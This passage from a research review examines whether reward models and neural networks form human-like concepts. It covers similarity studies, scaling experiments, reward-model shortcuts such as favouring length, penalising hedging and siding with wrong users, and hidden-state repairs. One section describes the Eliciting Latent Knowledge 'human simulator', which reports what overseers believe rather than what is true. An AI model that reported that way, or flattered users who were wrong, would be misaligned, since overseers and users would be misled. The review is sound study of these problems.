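Here $n$ is the number of items, $n_c$ is the number in group $c$, $\sigma_c^2$ is the spread of items within that group, and $\beta$ sets how much the spread matters. Complexity is the number of bits needed to identify an item's group. For eight items, it is 0 bits if they form one group, 1 bit if they form two groups of four, and 3 bits if each item is its own group. Finer groups lower the distortion but raise the complexity.

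The models' groupings scored as more efficient than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people keep distinctions that are inefficient by this measure but useful in context. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because the team formed the models' groups with an algorithm that minimises the spread within each group. The weak link with typicality does not depend on that choice of algorithm, and it matters more for reward models, which have to rank responses within the same broad category.

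### Model size, training data and training objective

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared many pretrained vision models on the odd-one-out test. Among models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, larger ones classified images better but did not agree more with people. Across all the models, the correlation between classification accuracy and odd-one-out accuracy was 0.10.

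The training objective and the data mattered much more. Networks with the same architecture but different objectives differed substantially, and models trained on very large, varied image collections or on captioned images did best. Food and animals were easy to recover from the networks' representations, while sports equipment and objects associated with royalty were harder.

The researchers also fitted a linear map from each model's representation to people's choices and tested it on objects left out of the fitting. The map raised agreement considerably. The table shows where each predictor falls between guessing (0%) and the estimated ceiling (100%).

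| Predictor | Odd-one-out accuracy | Distance from guessing to ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed word vectors | 43.5% | 30% |
| LLaMA3-70B hidden states | 52.4% | 56% |
| Best vision models, with a linear map | 60–61.5% | 79–83% |
| Dimensions fitted directly to people's choices | 64% | 91% |

The language model's score can't be compared directly with the vision models' scores, because the language model was given no pictures and had no map fitted to people's choices. The improvement from the map shows that much of the human structure was available in the vision models, but their raw distances gave it the wrong weight. Under the minimum-norm rule, those raw distances help determine which feature a reward model uses.

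The models trained on captioned images reached similar scores, although their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion pictures. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore doubted that more data of the same kind would close the remaining gap.

Language models show a similar pattern. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) collected 35,000 similarity judgements from each of 77 models with 100 million to 42 billion parameters. Fine-tuning to follow instructions was among the best predictors of agreement with people, and the total number of parameters had little influence. But the width of some layers did predict agreement, so some aspects of size may still matter.

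Instruction tuning may not have changed the models' concepts. The researchers inferred each model's representation from its answers to written questions, and a base model that often misunderstands the questions will give noisy answers even if its hidden states are human-like.

Developers can also add human structure deliberately. The survey *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* describes an earlier method, by Muttenthaler and others, that adjusts a vision model's representation to fit people's odd-one-out choices while preserving which images are close neighbours in it. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) extended this work in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. They trained a "teacher" model to imitate human judgements, used it to generate a very large set of artificial judgements, and fine-tuned existing vision models on those.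 The resulting models matched human judgements better on both fine and broad distinctions and performed better on unfamiliar kinds of images.

This is good evidence that representations need deliberate alignment. It also partly answers the objection about cost, because the teacher extended a limited set of human answers. But the teacher will pass on any mistakes it makes about people.

### Does agreement peak and then fall?

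Even if models become more human-like at first, they could diverge again once they outperform people. Fel, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in *Harmonizing the Object Recognition Strategies of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*. They compared the parts of an image that people found most useful for recognising an object with the parts that most affected a network's output. Across 84 networks, the more accurate ones tended to match people less closely. The trade-off was avoidable, since training networks to rely on the same parts as people improved both accuracy and agreement with people.

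By other measures, however, large vision models have become more like people. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) found that its model classified images by shape rather than texture 87% of the time when the two conflicted. People do so about 96% of the time, and most earlier networks did so far less often than the new model.

Research on reading offers the clearest case of a decline in language models. Readers slow down at unexpected words, and researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal:

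$$\text{surprisal}(w) = -\log_2 P(w \mid \text{preceding words})$$

The less probable a model finds a word, the higher the word's surprisal. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit to Human Reading Times?* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) compared models of different sizes from three families. Within each family, the larger models predicted text better, but their surprisal values predicted reading times worse. One reason is that large models have read enough to easily predict many rare names that still slow people down. In a follow-up, Oh and Schuler found that most models fitted reading times best after about 2 billion words or word fragments of training, a tiny fraction of what modern models receive.

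Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) dispute the conclusion that larger models are less human-like. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, they computed next-word probabilities from the models' middle layers instead of the last one. These probabilities fitted human reading data at least as well for larger models as for smaller ones. The larger models' final predictions had moved away from people's, but human-like predictions could still be computed from their middle layers.

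The vision results of Muttenthaler and colleagues are similar. Among the models trained on captioned images, the raw representations of better classifiers matched human judgments less closely. After the researchers fitted the linear map, the relationship between accuracy and agreement with people became slightly positive. Both results suggest that human-like structure often becomes less prominent rather than disappearing. That would fit the view that pretraining supplies the features but does not ensure that a reward uses them.

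Brain scans don't clearly show whether larger models represent language more as humans do. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, most studies find that larger models predict brain activity better, but in one study this advantage shrank or reversed after the researchers controlled for the length of the models' hidden states. In another study, models trained on 100 million words already matched brain activity nearly as well as models trained on billions. Most of the models in all this research are far weaker than those of 2026, so the studies cannot rule out that the match declines as models become more capable.

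### When a model knows more than the people who train it

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described what could go wrong in that case in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts very accurately what the cameras will show after each possible action, perhaps using concepts that people lack. If a thief places a convincing picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the system may encode the fact that the diamond is gone, while everyone watching the footage thinks it is safe.

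The developers want to ask the system whether the diamond is really there, so they train a "reporter" that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions. They can only train it on answers that people believe. Two very different reporters would do well:

- A *direct translator* finds what the predictor encodes about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the footage would believe, and reports that.

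If the training answers are all correct, a perfect translator and a perfect simulator get the same score. If people made mistakes in those answers, the simulator scores higher. Suppose people answered 30 of 1,000 training questions wrong. The translator would match 970 of their answers, while the simulator would match all 1,000.

The translator has to convert the predictor's concepts into ours, so it becomes more complicated as the two sets of concepts diverge, and developers may not be able to rely on training to favour it for being simpler. The simulator needs only a model of how people draw conclusions from what they see. Divergence would therefore make the simulator relatively easier to learn just when people most need the translator.

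The same ambiguity applies to a reward model, which can score whether an answer is good or whether a labeler would think it is. As with label bias, more data from the same labelers would not help.

This is a worst-case argument rather than a prediction, because Christiano, Cotra and Xu were looking for a training method that would work even if a system's concepts were very unlike ours. If Wentworth is right that predictors tend to form the same abstractions as people, a translator for "the diamond is in the vault" could be simple. The studies of object concepts give some evidence that this is true for diamonds, but much less that it is true for "this advice is in the user's interest".

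### Single neurons

Recent work on individual neurons makes it less likely that large models rely mostly on alien concepts. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that researchers were largely mistaken in their long-held belief that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron when they run short of space. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggested that, when positive and negative activations are counted separately, roughly 90% of its neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% remain unexplained.

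Many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things turn out to have developed from a single concept. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one concept. The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), tested a different model and found that most neurons had a single or dominant role, though some combined unrelated ones.

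*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron activates for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of a Gospel, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper.

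"John" is easy to recognise and is a useful grouping for predicting text, but no person would put a Gospel writer and a piece of software in the same category because they share a name. A neuron that researchers label "honesty" might likewise respond to discussions of honesty, or to a sincere tone, rather than to honest answers. People, or AI systems trained on human text, also choose these labels while looking for concepts they already have.

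Legible neurons do not make the whole model legible either. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest. How a model weighs honesty against kindness would depend on how these neurons combine, which the counts of single-concept neurons do not measure.

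### Objects and values

Very little of this evidence concerns the concepts that reward models need most. The 1,854 THINGS objects are all concrete and easy to name. Honesty and helpfulness are evaluative concepts, so applying them involves judging what is good. For example, a worried patient could be told a blunt truth, a gentle truth or a comforting lie. Asked which reply is the odd one out, someone who cares most about honesty will pick the lie, and someone who cares most about comfort will pick the blunt truth. Both see the same features but weigh them differently, so a model could match people on every object in THINGS and it would still be unclear which of these two people it should follow. Most of these studies also average thousands of people's answers, which hides such disagreements.

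Recognising emotion is a little closer to moral judgement. Studdiford and colleagues repeated their analysis with 213 emotion words, and *Multimodal large language models converge on the human-like geometry of abstract emotion* applies the odd-one-out test to videos, using 30,000 judgements from 100 people. But recognising that a video is frightening is still different from judging whether it is right to frighten someone.

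The direct evidence on moral concepts is limited and mixed. In experiments by Wynn and colleagues, even the closest language model matched people only moderately on which actions were alike. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* describes a study in which fine-tuning models on moral reasoning did not consistently improve their match to brain activity.

One test in the neuron research is closer to what a reward model does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected individual neurons to detect harmful text, without training on labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than trained classifiers. Pretraining and instruction tuning had given these models a usable notion of harm.

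## How shortcuts change as reward models grow

The most direct test of the scale view is to train reward models of several sizes, or on several amounts of preference data, while keeping everything else nearly the same, and measure how much each relies on a shortcut. Few experiments do this, and most published comparisons are between a small reward model and a large one with a different base model or different training data.

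### Fifteen million forum votes

The largest experiment of this kind comes from the Alibaba team that builds the Qwen language models. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, collected about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on these pairs, using a scalar head and the same training settings for each size. They then followed the loss on three kinds of test:

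- Adversarial tests pair a good answer with one that reads well but contains an inserted factual error, wanders off topic or leaves something out.
- Objective tests pair correct and incorrect responses to tasks with a checkable answer, such as mathematics, programming and science questions.
- Subjective tests record which answer people preferred, or which one GPT-4 preferred when following written guidelines.

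On the adversarial tests, the loss fell as a power law with more preference data at all three model sizes, so each doubling of the data cut it by about the same percentage. On the six objective tests, more data helped only if the model was large enough. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none of them, the 7-billion model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, and the 72-billion model improved on all six. On the subjective tests, no model improved steadily with more data, and the 72-billion model did no better than the 7-billion one.

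The adversarial results favour the scale view, because the bad answers in those tests are designed to look good. Wang and colleagues suggest that reward models rate such answers too highly partly because they were trained on too little preference data.

### How closely the model's choices follow length

The team also measured reliance on style directly, using the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

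$$\phi = \frac{n_{11}n_{00} - n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{n_{1\cdot}\,n_{0\cdot}\,n_{\cdot 1}\,n_{\cdot 0}}}$$

Here one variable is whether the model picks the first answer in a pair, and the other is whether that answer is longer. $n_{11}$ is the number of pairs where both variables are true, $n_{10}$ the number where only the first variable is true, and so on. The terms in the denominator are row and column totals. If the order of the answers is random, $\phi$ is twice the share of pairs in which the model picks the longer answer, minus 1. A model that picks the longer answer 60% of the time has a $\phi$ of 0.2.

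The models' predictions correlated positively with length, more strongly than human votes did. The models' correlation tended to fall as model size or the amount of preference data grew, but it stayed above the human level. The pattern was the same but weaker for formatting such as headings and bullet points.

The researchers then split the validation pairs by whether people preferred the longer or the shorter answer. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of the longer-preferred pairs but only 57% of the shorter-preferred ones. Accuracy on the longer-preferred pairs then stayed roughly constant, while accuracy on the others rose with the logarithm of the amount of data. The model had learned the majority pattern, a preference for longer answers, almost at once, and its later improvement came mostly on the exceptions.

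Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 60% of pairs, so that $\phi$ for the human votes is 0.20. If the model's accuracy is 82% on those pairs and 57% on the rest, it picks the longer answer in 66.4% of all pairs (49.2% correctly and 17.2% wrongly). Its $\phi$ is then 0.33 and its overall accuracy is 72%. A model with the same overall accuracy whose errors were unrelated to length would have a $\phi$ of 0.09. If the first model's accuracy on the pairs where people prefer the shorter answer rises to 70%, its $\phi$ falls to 0.22.

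This is the best evidence for the scale view. The experiment varied model size over a 48-fold range, varied preference data separately, and measured reliance on a known shortcut, which fell while accuracy rose. The mechanism is also plausible. Picking the longer answer is a good guess when a model can't identify the better one from its content, and the model relies less on guessing as it gets better at judging content.

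However, by fitting the votes more closely, scale moves the model's correlation with length only as far as the voters' own, so any label bias towards length would remain. The phi coefficient also measures only correlation, so it does not show whether a reward responds to length or to thoroughness. The team tracked only length and formatting, so the models could have been coming to rely on something else.

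The safety tests provide weak evidence of this. Late in training, the loss rose on requests that sound harmful but are not. On a broader harmlessness test, the loss fell for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and rose for the 72-billion-parameter one. Models that increasingly penalized alarming words would produce this pattern, although Wang and colleagues suggest that the models may have become cautious because an innocent-looking request can still help someone do harm.

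### What a correction for style recovers

A second set of results in the same paper isolates the size of the base model more cleanly. The researchers fine-tuned ordinary 7- and 72-billion Qwen2.5 models, without the forum training, on three smaller sets of preferences. They scored each model twice, first with its raw reward and then with a correction for style:

$$R = \alpha\,D + \beta^\top Z$$

$D$ is the difference between the two answers' rewards, and $Z$ lists their differences in length, headings, lists and bold text. The researchers chose the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that best predicted the right answers on each test. The table gives accuracy on the test with inserted factual errors, where guessing would score 50%.

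| Preference data | 7B, raw | 72B, raw | 7B, corrected | 72B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs) | 51.9% | 77.5% | 78.3% | 81.0% |
| UltraFeedback (about 100,000) | 57.4% | 70.9% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| RLHFlow (about 800,000) | 57.0% | 77.1% | 82.2% | 85.7% |

The larger model leads by 14 to 26 points on raw scores, but by at most 3.5 after the correction. The smaller model could apparently recognise most of the errors, but its reward gave too much weight to style. Using a larger base model reduced that fault without any targeted correction, as the scale view predicts. But adjusting a few weights helped the small model at least as much as a tenfold increase in size did, which one would expect if the right features were already available.

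The corrected scores are probably somewhat too high. Because the correction uses the test's own answers, it can benefit from any tendency for the wrong answers to be longer or shorter. Wang and colleagues found such a tendency in one batch of programming answers, where the correct answer was usually shorter (a correlation of −0.6), and they removed that batch.

Fine-tuning can also undo some of the gains from scale. After the forum training alone, WorldPM scored about 90% on the inserted-error test. When the researchers fine-tuned the 72-billion-parameter version on the three smaller data sets, it scored between 79% and 85%, even with the correction. They suggest that fine-tuning disrupts simple features and moves the model's performance towards the level the new data would support. A developer who relies on large-scale preference training to remove a shortcut therefore has to check that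 fine-tuning on a smaller data set does not bring it back.

### Do annotators want neutral style?

Wang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the flat results on subjective tests. They think many annotators like long, heavily formatted answers, and that larger models score lower because they no longer favour such answers. Correcting for style helped more as models and data grew, both on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two chatbots' answers, and on GPT-4's judgements. With this correction, the 72-billion-parameter model generally beat the 7-billion one.

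But style cannot be the whole explanation. More preference data brought no improvement even after the correction. On HelpSteer2, where trained annotators followed specific guidelines, the correction made little difference, and the loss still did not fall with more data.

Whether a declining effect of length on reward scores counts as progress depends on how the answers are judged. When the team used its reward models to pick the best of 256 answers, the chosen answers became shorter as preference training went on. Scores on Arena Hard, a benchmark whose AI judge is told to value concise answers, kept rising until about 10 million preference pairs. On AlpacaEval, whose judge is told only to choose the best output from a human perspective, the 72-billion-parameter model's score peaked at 0.6 million pairs.

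Some of the preference for longer answers is surely considered judgement. Someone who asks how to treat a burn may need five steps, and an answer with only two is shorter because it leaves out steps they need. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes earlier work in which two methods of suppressing length lowered overall agreement with annotators and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer. Length should have no effect on reward *when the content is equal*, and a correlation of zero between reward and length would overshoot that goal. To test whether a reward model meets it, researchers would have to pad or trim answers without changing their content.

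### Cues in the text of image tasks

Reward models for systems that answer questions about images can take a different shortcut by judging the answer without using the image. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models separately on three data sets, starting from an 8-billion-parameter model that accepts images and text. Accuracy averaged 91.4% on new examples from the training data set but 68.1% on examples from the other two. Removing the images at test time lowered accuracy on new examples from the training data set by only 2.8 points.

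To see how much this mattered on unfamiliar data, the researchers trained a second reward model on the same comparisons without the images. They then split each unfamiliar test set into pairs that this text-only model got right and pairs that it got wrong. On average, the full model was 39.5 points more accurate on the first group. The gap may partly reflect pairs that are hard for any model, but accuracy also fell only slightly without the images, which together with the gap suggests that the full model relied heavily on the text.

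In POVID, the most extreme data set, the bad answers are good ones with false details inserted. These details are often irrelevant to the question, so the text-only model could spot the bad answer 99.5% of the time. The full model scored 100% on POVID but 47.8%, slightly worse than guessing, on a data set in which people had corrected a model's real mistakes.

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of 2 and 4 billion parameters. Larger models were more accurate overall, but all three sizes did poorly when moved from POVID to the human-corrected data. To push the models to use the image, the researchers also gave more weight to training comparisons that were difficult for the text-only model. This raised average accuracy on unfamiliar data by 6.4 points at 2 billion parameters, 6.8 at 4 billion and 10.4 at 8 billion. Larger models may have gained more because they had encoded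 more of the image than their rewards were using. However, three sizes within a fourfold range are too few to establish a trend, and the researchers report the gap between the two groups of pairs only for the largest model.

More preference data did not help much either. Increasing the number of instructions from the largest data set, VLFeedback, from 3,000 to 79,000 raised average accuracy on the other two from 78.8% to 79.3%.

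Li and colleagues also ran a kind of intervention that Lovering and colleagues did not. They made visual features easier to extract by letting the model divide each image into more tiles, which gave it finer detail. For two of the three training sets, accuracy on unfamiliar data generally rose and reliance on text fell. The effect was small, and going from 6 tiles to 12 barely reduced the reliance on text, but it is evidence that making the right feature easier to extract changes what the reward model uses.

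### Video models and reasoning judges

Two other comparisons are often relevant to claims about scale, although neither measured a shortcut. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained reward models for generated video at 1, 8 and 14 billion parameters on the same human labels. They tested the models on videos from generators that had supplied no training data, and recorded accuracy and the margin, the average difference in score between good and bad videos.

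| Parameters | Realism: accuracy | Realism: margin | Match to prompt: accuracy | Match to prompt: margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 77.7% | 2.95 | 58.5% | 0.33 |
| 8 billion | 81.4% | 5.51 | 63.5% | 0.92 |
| 14 billion | 81.7% | 5.19 | 65.3% | 0.71 |

As the model grew from 8 to 14 billion parameters, the margin on unfamiliar videos fell for both qualities, while the margin on familiar videos rose slightly. Lian and colleagues suggest that the largest model had begun to overfit and needed more varied data. That is possible, but the share of pairs ranked correctly continued to rise slightly. The fall in the realism margin was also modest. In a separate test, changing which layers of the 14-billion model fed the reward moved that margin between 5.17 and 5.39, a range about two thirds the size of the drop from 8 to 14 billion. These results are clearer evidence of diminishing returns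 than of harm from size.

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies judges that write out criteria or solve the problem themselves before choosing between two answers. Judges built on Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters averaged 73.9%, 77.8% and 81.2% across three benchmarks. Training also improved the larger models more. The paper contrasts these results with those of reward models that output only a score, where some larger models did no better than smaller ones.

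Their examples are weak evidence against scale. The 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model averaged 73.6%, and the 7-billion-parameter one averaged 73.9%. But the larger model led on two of the three benchmarks, by 2.6 and 1.2 points, and trailed by 4.2 on the third. The Skywork example compares models built on Llama and Gemma, so they differ in more than size. Reward models that only output scores can also benefit from size, as WorldPM did. For code, *CodeScaler* (2026) reports that reward models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters scored 78.8%, 82.9% and 84.1% on RM-Bench.

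Chen and colleagues also varied the number of tokens a judge may write before deciding, a kind of scale the other studies did not vary. The judge's accuracy improved as the limit rose from 512 to 8,192. In one example, a judge trained without worked examples of good reasoning preferred a list of sickle-cell symptoms because it was comprehensive and well organised, although some of the symptoms were wrong. The fully trained judge gave accuracy the most weight and chose the other answer. Writing out the criteria may make a shortcut easier to avoid, but one example cannot show how often this happens.

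### What each study scaled

| Study | What grew | Range | Measure of shortcut use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Base model | 1.5 to 72 billion parameters | Correlation with length and formatting |
| | Preference data | Up to 15 million pairs | The same |
| Li and colleagues | Base model | 2 to 8 billion parameters | Accuracy on unfamiliar data |
| | Preference data | 3,000 to 79,000 instructions | The same |
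| Lian and colleagues | Base model | 1 to 14 billion parameters | None |
| Chen and colleagues | Base model | 7 to 32 billion parameters | None |
| | Length of reasoning | 512 to 8,192 tokens | None |

None of these experiments varied the amount of pretraining separately from the size of the base model. Dou and colleagues came closer with the reward models they pretrained to compare policies. Validation loss fell as a power law in both model size, from 50 million to 1 billion parameters, and training compute. But validation loss, like accuracy on ordinary comparisons, can improve because a model uses a shortcut better.

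Experiments from late 2026 cover a wider range of reward model sizes but do not measure shortcuts. The largest reward model, in *DRT* (2026), has 235 billion parameters, and policies trained with any of the models from 14 billion parameters up scored within one point of the policy trained with the largest. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested judges from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that policies trained with larger judges were mostly better. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons. By that rule, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the gain by only about 40%.

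Differences in the training data explain the apparent conflict between the results on model size. The forum votes include many pairs in which the shorter answer won, so a model can reduce its loss only by finding a better signal than length, and larger models were better at finding one. In POVID, the text alone is enough to identify the preferred answer in about 199 of 200 pairs, so a larger model has almost nothing to gain from using the image.

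The results on preference data are harder to reconcile. VLFeedback contains examples that contradict the shortcut, since the text-only model failed on about 15% of its test pairs. Yet training on 26 times as much VLFeedback data improved accuracy on unfamiliar data by only half a point, while WorldPM kept improving on adversarial tests as its training data grew. VLFeedback may be too small, since its full set of 79,000 instructions is far smaller than WorldPM's 15 million pairs. Its labels also came from an AI system, GPT-4V, and the researchers kept the image encoder fixed during training. Any of these differences could explain the result, and no experiment has varied them one at a time.

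## Shortcuts that remain in leading reward models

Scaling experiments show how reliance on a shortcut changes as a reward model grows, but not how much remains in the models developers use. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts in five public reward models. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and are built on Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Qwen3 (8 billion) and a smaller Qwen3 (0.6 billion). The fourth, from the Allen Institute for AI, is built on the same Llama model. These four ranked near the top of RewardBench 2, a widely used benchmark, and the Skywork Llama model ranked first. The fifth dates from 2023 and is built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

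### Changing one feature at a time

The researchers mostly used questions with known answers, so they could change one feature of a response while keeping its correctness fixed.

A test for length bias used school maths problems. Each model compared a wrong solution of about 184 words with a correct one of about 171 words, then with the same correct solution padded to about 477 words. Padding should not affect how often the correct solution scores higher, but it raised that rate from 49.5% to 83.7% for the DeBERTa model, which shows the familiar bias towards long answers. The four newer models had the opposite bias. The Allen model's accuracy fell from 81.2% to 56.2%, so it often scored a concise wrong solution above a long correct one. Developers had curated the newer models' training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

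To test how reward models treat hedging, the team put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before the correct answer. A reward model may reasonably score this a little lower than a direct answer, but should still score it above a wrong one. On average, hedging cut accuracy by 22.6 percentage points. The models also penalised hedging when it was appropriate. Given a confident and a hedged version of the same wrong answer to an exam question, the Skywork Llama model favoured the hedged version only 2.4% of the time.

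To test whether reward models favour agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues took only the questions that a model ranked correctly and added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer to the prompt. The five models then favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. These rates somewhat overstate the problem, because a model can rank a multiple-choice question correctly by luck. If a model can identify the right answer to half the questions and picks at random among four options on the rest, it gets 62.5% right, a fifth of them by luck. On that fifth, it has no good basis for rejecting the user's suggestion.

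The models' accuracy on maths questions also varied with whether the correct option was A, B, C or D, with a standard deviation of 8 to 28 points.

Finally, the team tested whether the reward models favor the style of particular language models. They measured how much more probable each response was under one language model than under nine others, and correlated this with the reward. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (correlations of 0.18 to 0.37). The test did not control for quality, so some of the correlation may be because such text is better.

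### Size against training recipe

The four newer models allow a rough comparison between the effect of size and the effect of how developers trained them.

| Test | Skywork Qwen, 0.6B | Skywork Qwen, 8B | Skywork Llama, 8B | Allen Llama, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the user's wrong answer | 43% | 24% | 31% | 58% |
| Accuracy lost to hedging (points) | 30.6 | 23.1 | 27.1 | 22.6 |
| Accuracy lost to padding (points) | 11.8 | 13.9 | 7.5 | 25.0 |
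| Spread across option positions, maths (points) | 17.2 | 7.8 | 7.6 | 10.8 |

The two Qwen models share a training recipe. The larger one sided with users who were wrong much less often and was less sensitive to position, but it lost slightly more accuracy to padding. The two Llama models are the same size, yet one sided with users who were wrong almost twice as often as the other and lost over three times as much accuracy to padding. With only one pair for each comparison, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the training recipe matters at least as much as a thirteenfold increase in size.

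RM-Bench provides a comparison across more models. On its hard pairs the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, and on its easy pairs the correct one does. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists these scores on the hard pairs, where guessing would score 50%:

| Reward model | Parameters | Accuracy on hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 340 billion | 56.1% |
| Skywork, earlier series, Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 42.1% |
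| Skywork, earlier series, Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 49.3% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 54.8% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 59.7% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 | 4 billion | 67.9% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 | 8 billion | 70.1% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 86.5% |
| The same, trained on 40 million pairs | 8 billion | 93.5% |

Larger models do better when the training recipe stays the same, as the four Qwen models show. But changing the recipe raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 49.3% to 86.5%, and a 340-billion-parameter model scored about the same as the newer 0.6-billion one. The result with 40 million pairs agrees with WorldPM's finding that more preference data reduces reliance on style. This shortcut has nearly disappeared from the best open models.

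However, the Skywork Llama model that scores 86.5% here also lost 27 points to hedging and followed mistaken users 31% of the time. Good performance on conflict pairs for formatting therefore gives little assurance that a model avoids other shortcuts.

RewardBench 2 is even less informative about these shortcuts. It tests whether a model scores a good response above one or more worse ones, on tasks that include chat, reasoning and safety. In tests by Fein and colleagues, the Skywork Llama model scored 89.4%, the larger Qwen 85.4%, the Allen model 79.8% and the smaller Qwen 69.8%. The Allen model beat the smaller Qwen by 10 points even though it agreed more often with users who were wrong. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) also found surface patterns in the benchmark's data that are associated with the labels, so a model could earn some of its score through shortcuts.

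### Removing a direction from the hidden state

Fein and colleagues then tried to repair the models without retraining them. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect examples that differ in one feature, such as padded and unpadded versions of the same solutions. A few hundred are usually enough.
2. Average the final hidden states of each group, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction $p$.
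3. For each new response, remove the part of its hidden state $h$ that lies along $p$:

$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

4. Compute the score from $h'$ with the original head.

For a linear head with weights $w$, the new score is

$$r' = w^\top h' + b = r - (w^\top p)(p^\top h)$$

This is the same as replacing $w$ with $w - (w^\top p)\,p$, so the repair leaves what the network has computed unchanged and only stops the reward from using the direction $p$.

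The hedging repair reduced the penalty on hedged correct answers from an average of 22.6 points to within 4 points of zero in every model. The length repair recovered over 70% of the accuracy lost to padding in three of the four newer models, but only about a quarter in the Skywork Llama model. The position repair reduced sensitivity to position in some models and left it unchanged in others. The length and position repairs each lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%, while the hedging repair did not lower it.

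Before the hedging repair, the Skywork Llama model favoured the confident version of a correct exam answer about 99% of the time, whether or not it had ranked that question correctly. Afterwards, it favoured the confident version on 65% of the questions it had ranked correctly and 34% of those it had got wrong. The hidden state therefore carried some information about whether the model was likely to be right, but a general penalty on hedging had masked it in the reward. This supports the view that pretrained models can have the right features even when the reward does not reflect them.

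The repair did not work as well on agreement with the user. On one set of questions, it cut the larger Qwen model's agreement with wrong users from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, it also cut agreement with users who were right, from 57.0% to 16.8%.

This can happen when the direction mixes a good feature with a bad one. Suppose the head gives correctness a weight of 2 and agreement a weight of 1, and the direction found from the examples has components of 0.6 for correctness and 0.8 for agreement. Then $w^\top p = 2$, and the new weights are $2 - 1.2 = 0.8$ for correctness and $1 - 1.6 = -0.6$ for agreement. The reward now penalises agreement and gives correctness less than half its former weight.

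A further test suggests that reweighting cannot fully solve the problem. Fein and colleagues trained probes on the final hidden state to distinguish agreement with a user who is right from agreement with one who is wrong. The probes scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance, so the distinction is barely available at that layer. An earlier layer might encode it, since each model could rank answers to the same questions correctly when the user made no suggestion.

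Model size may help with this. The probe scored 0.57 on the smaller Qwen model and 0.77 on the larger one, which also followed users who were wrong less often. It scored about 0.61 on both Llama models, although they differed greatly in how often they followed users who were wrong. These results are consistent with size making the information the probe detects more available and the training recipe affecting whether the model uses it, but four models are too few to establish this.

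Reward models' preference for the style of particular models is also hard to remove. Fein and colleagues argue that no single direction captures style, because it is entangled with content and varies with the prompt.

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) reduced reward models' preference for formatting. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state into many features, only a few of them active at once, and switched off the ten features most associated with formatting. Across six reward models built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, accuracy on RM-Bench rose by an average of 7.3 points on hard pairs and fell by 5.1 on easy pairs. The drop is expected because formatting had been helping the models on the easy pairs.

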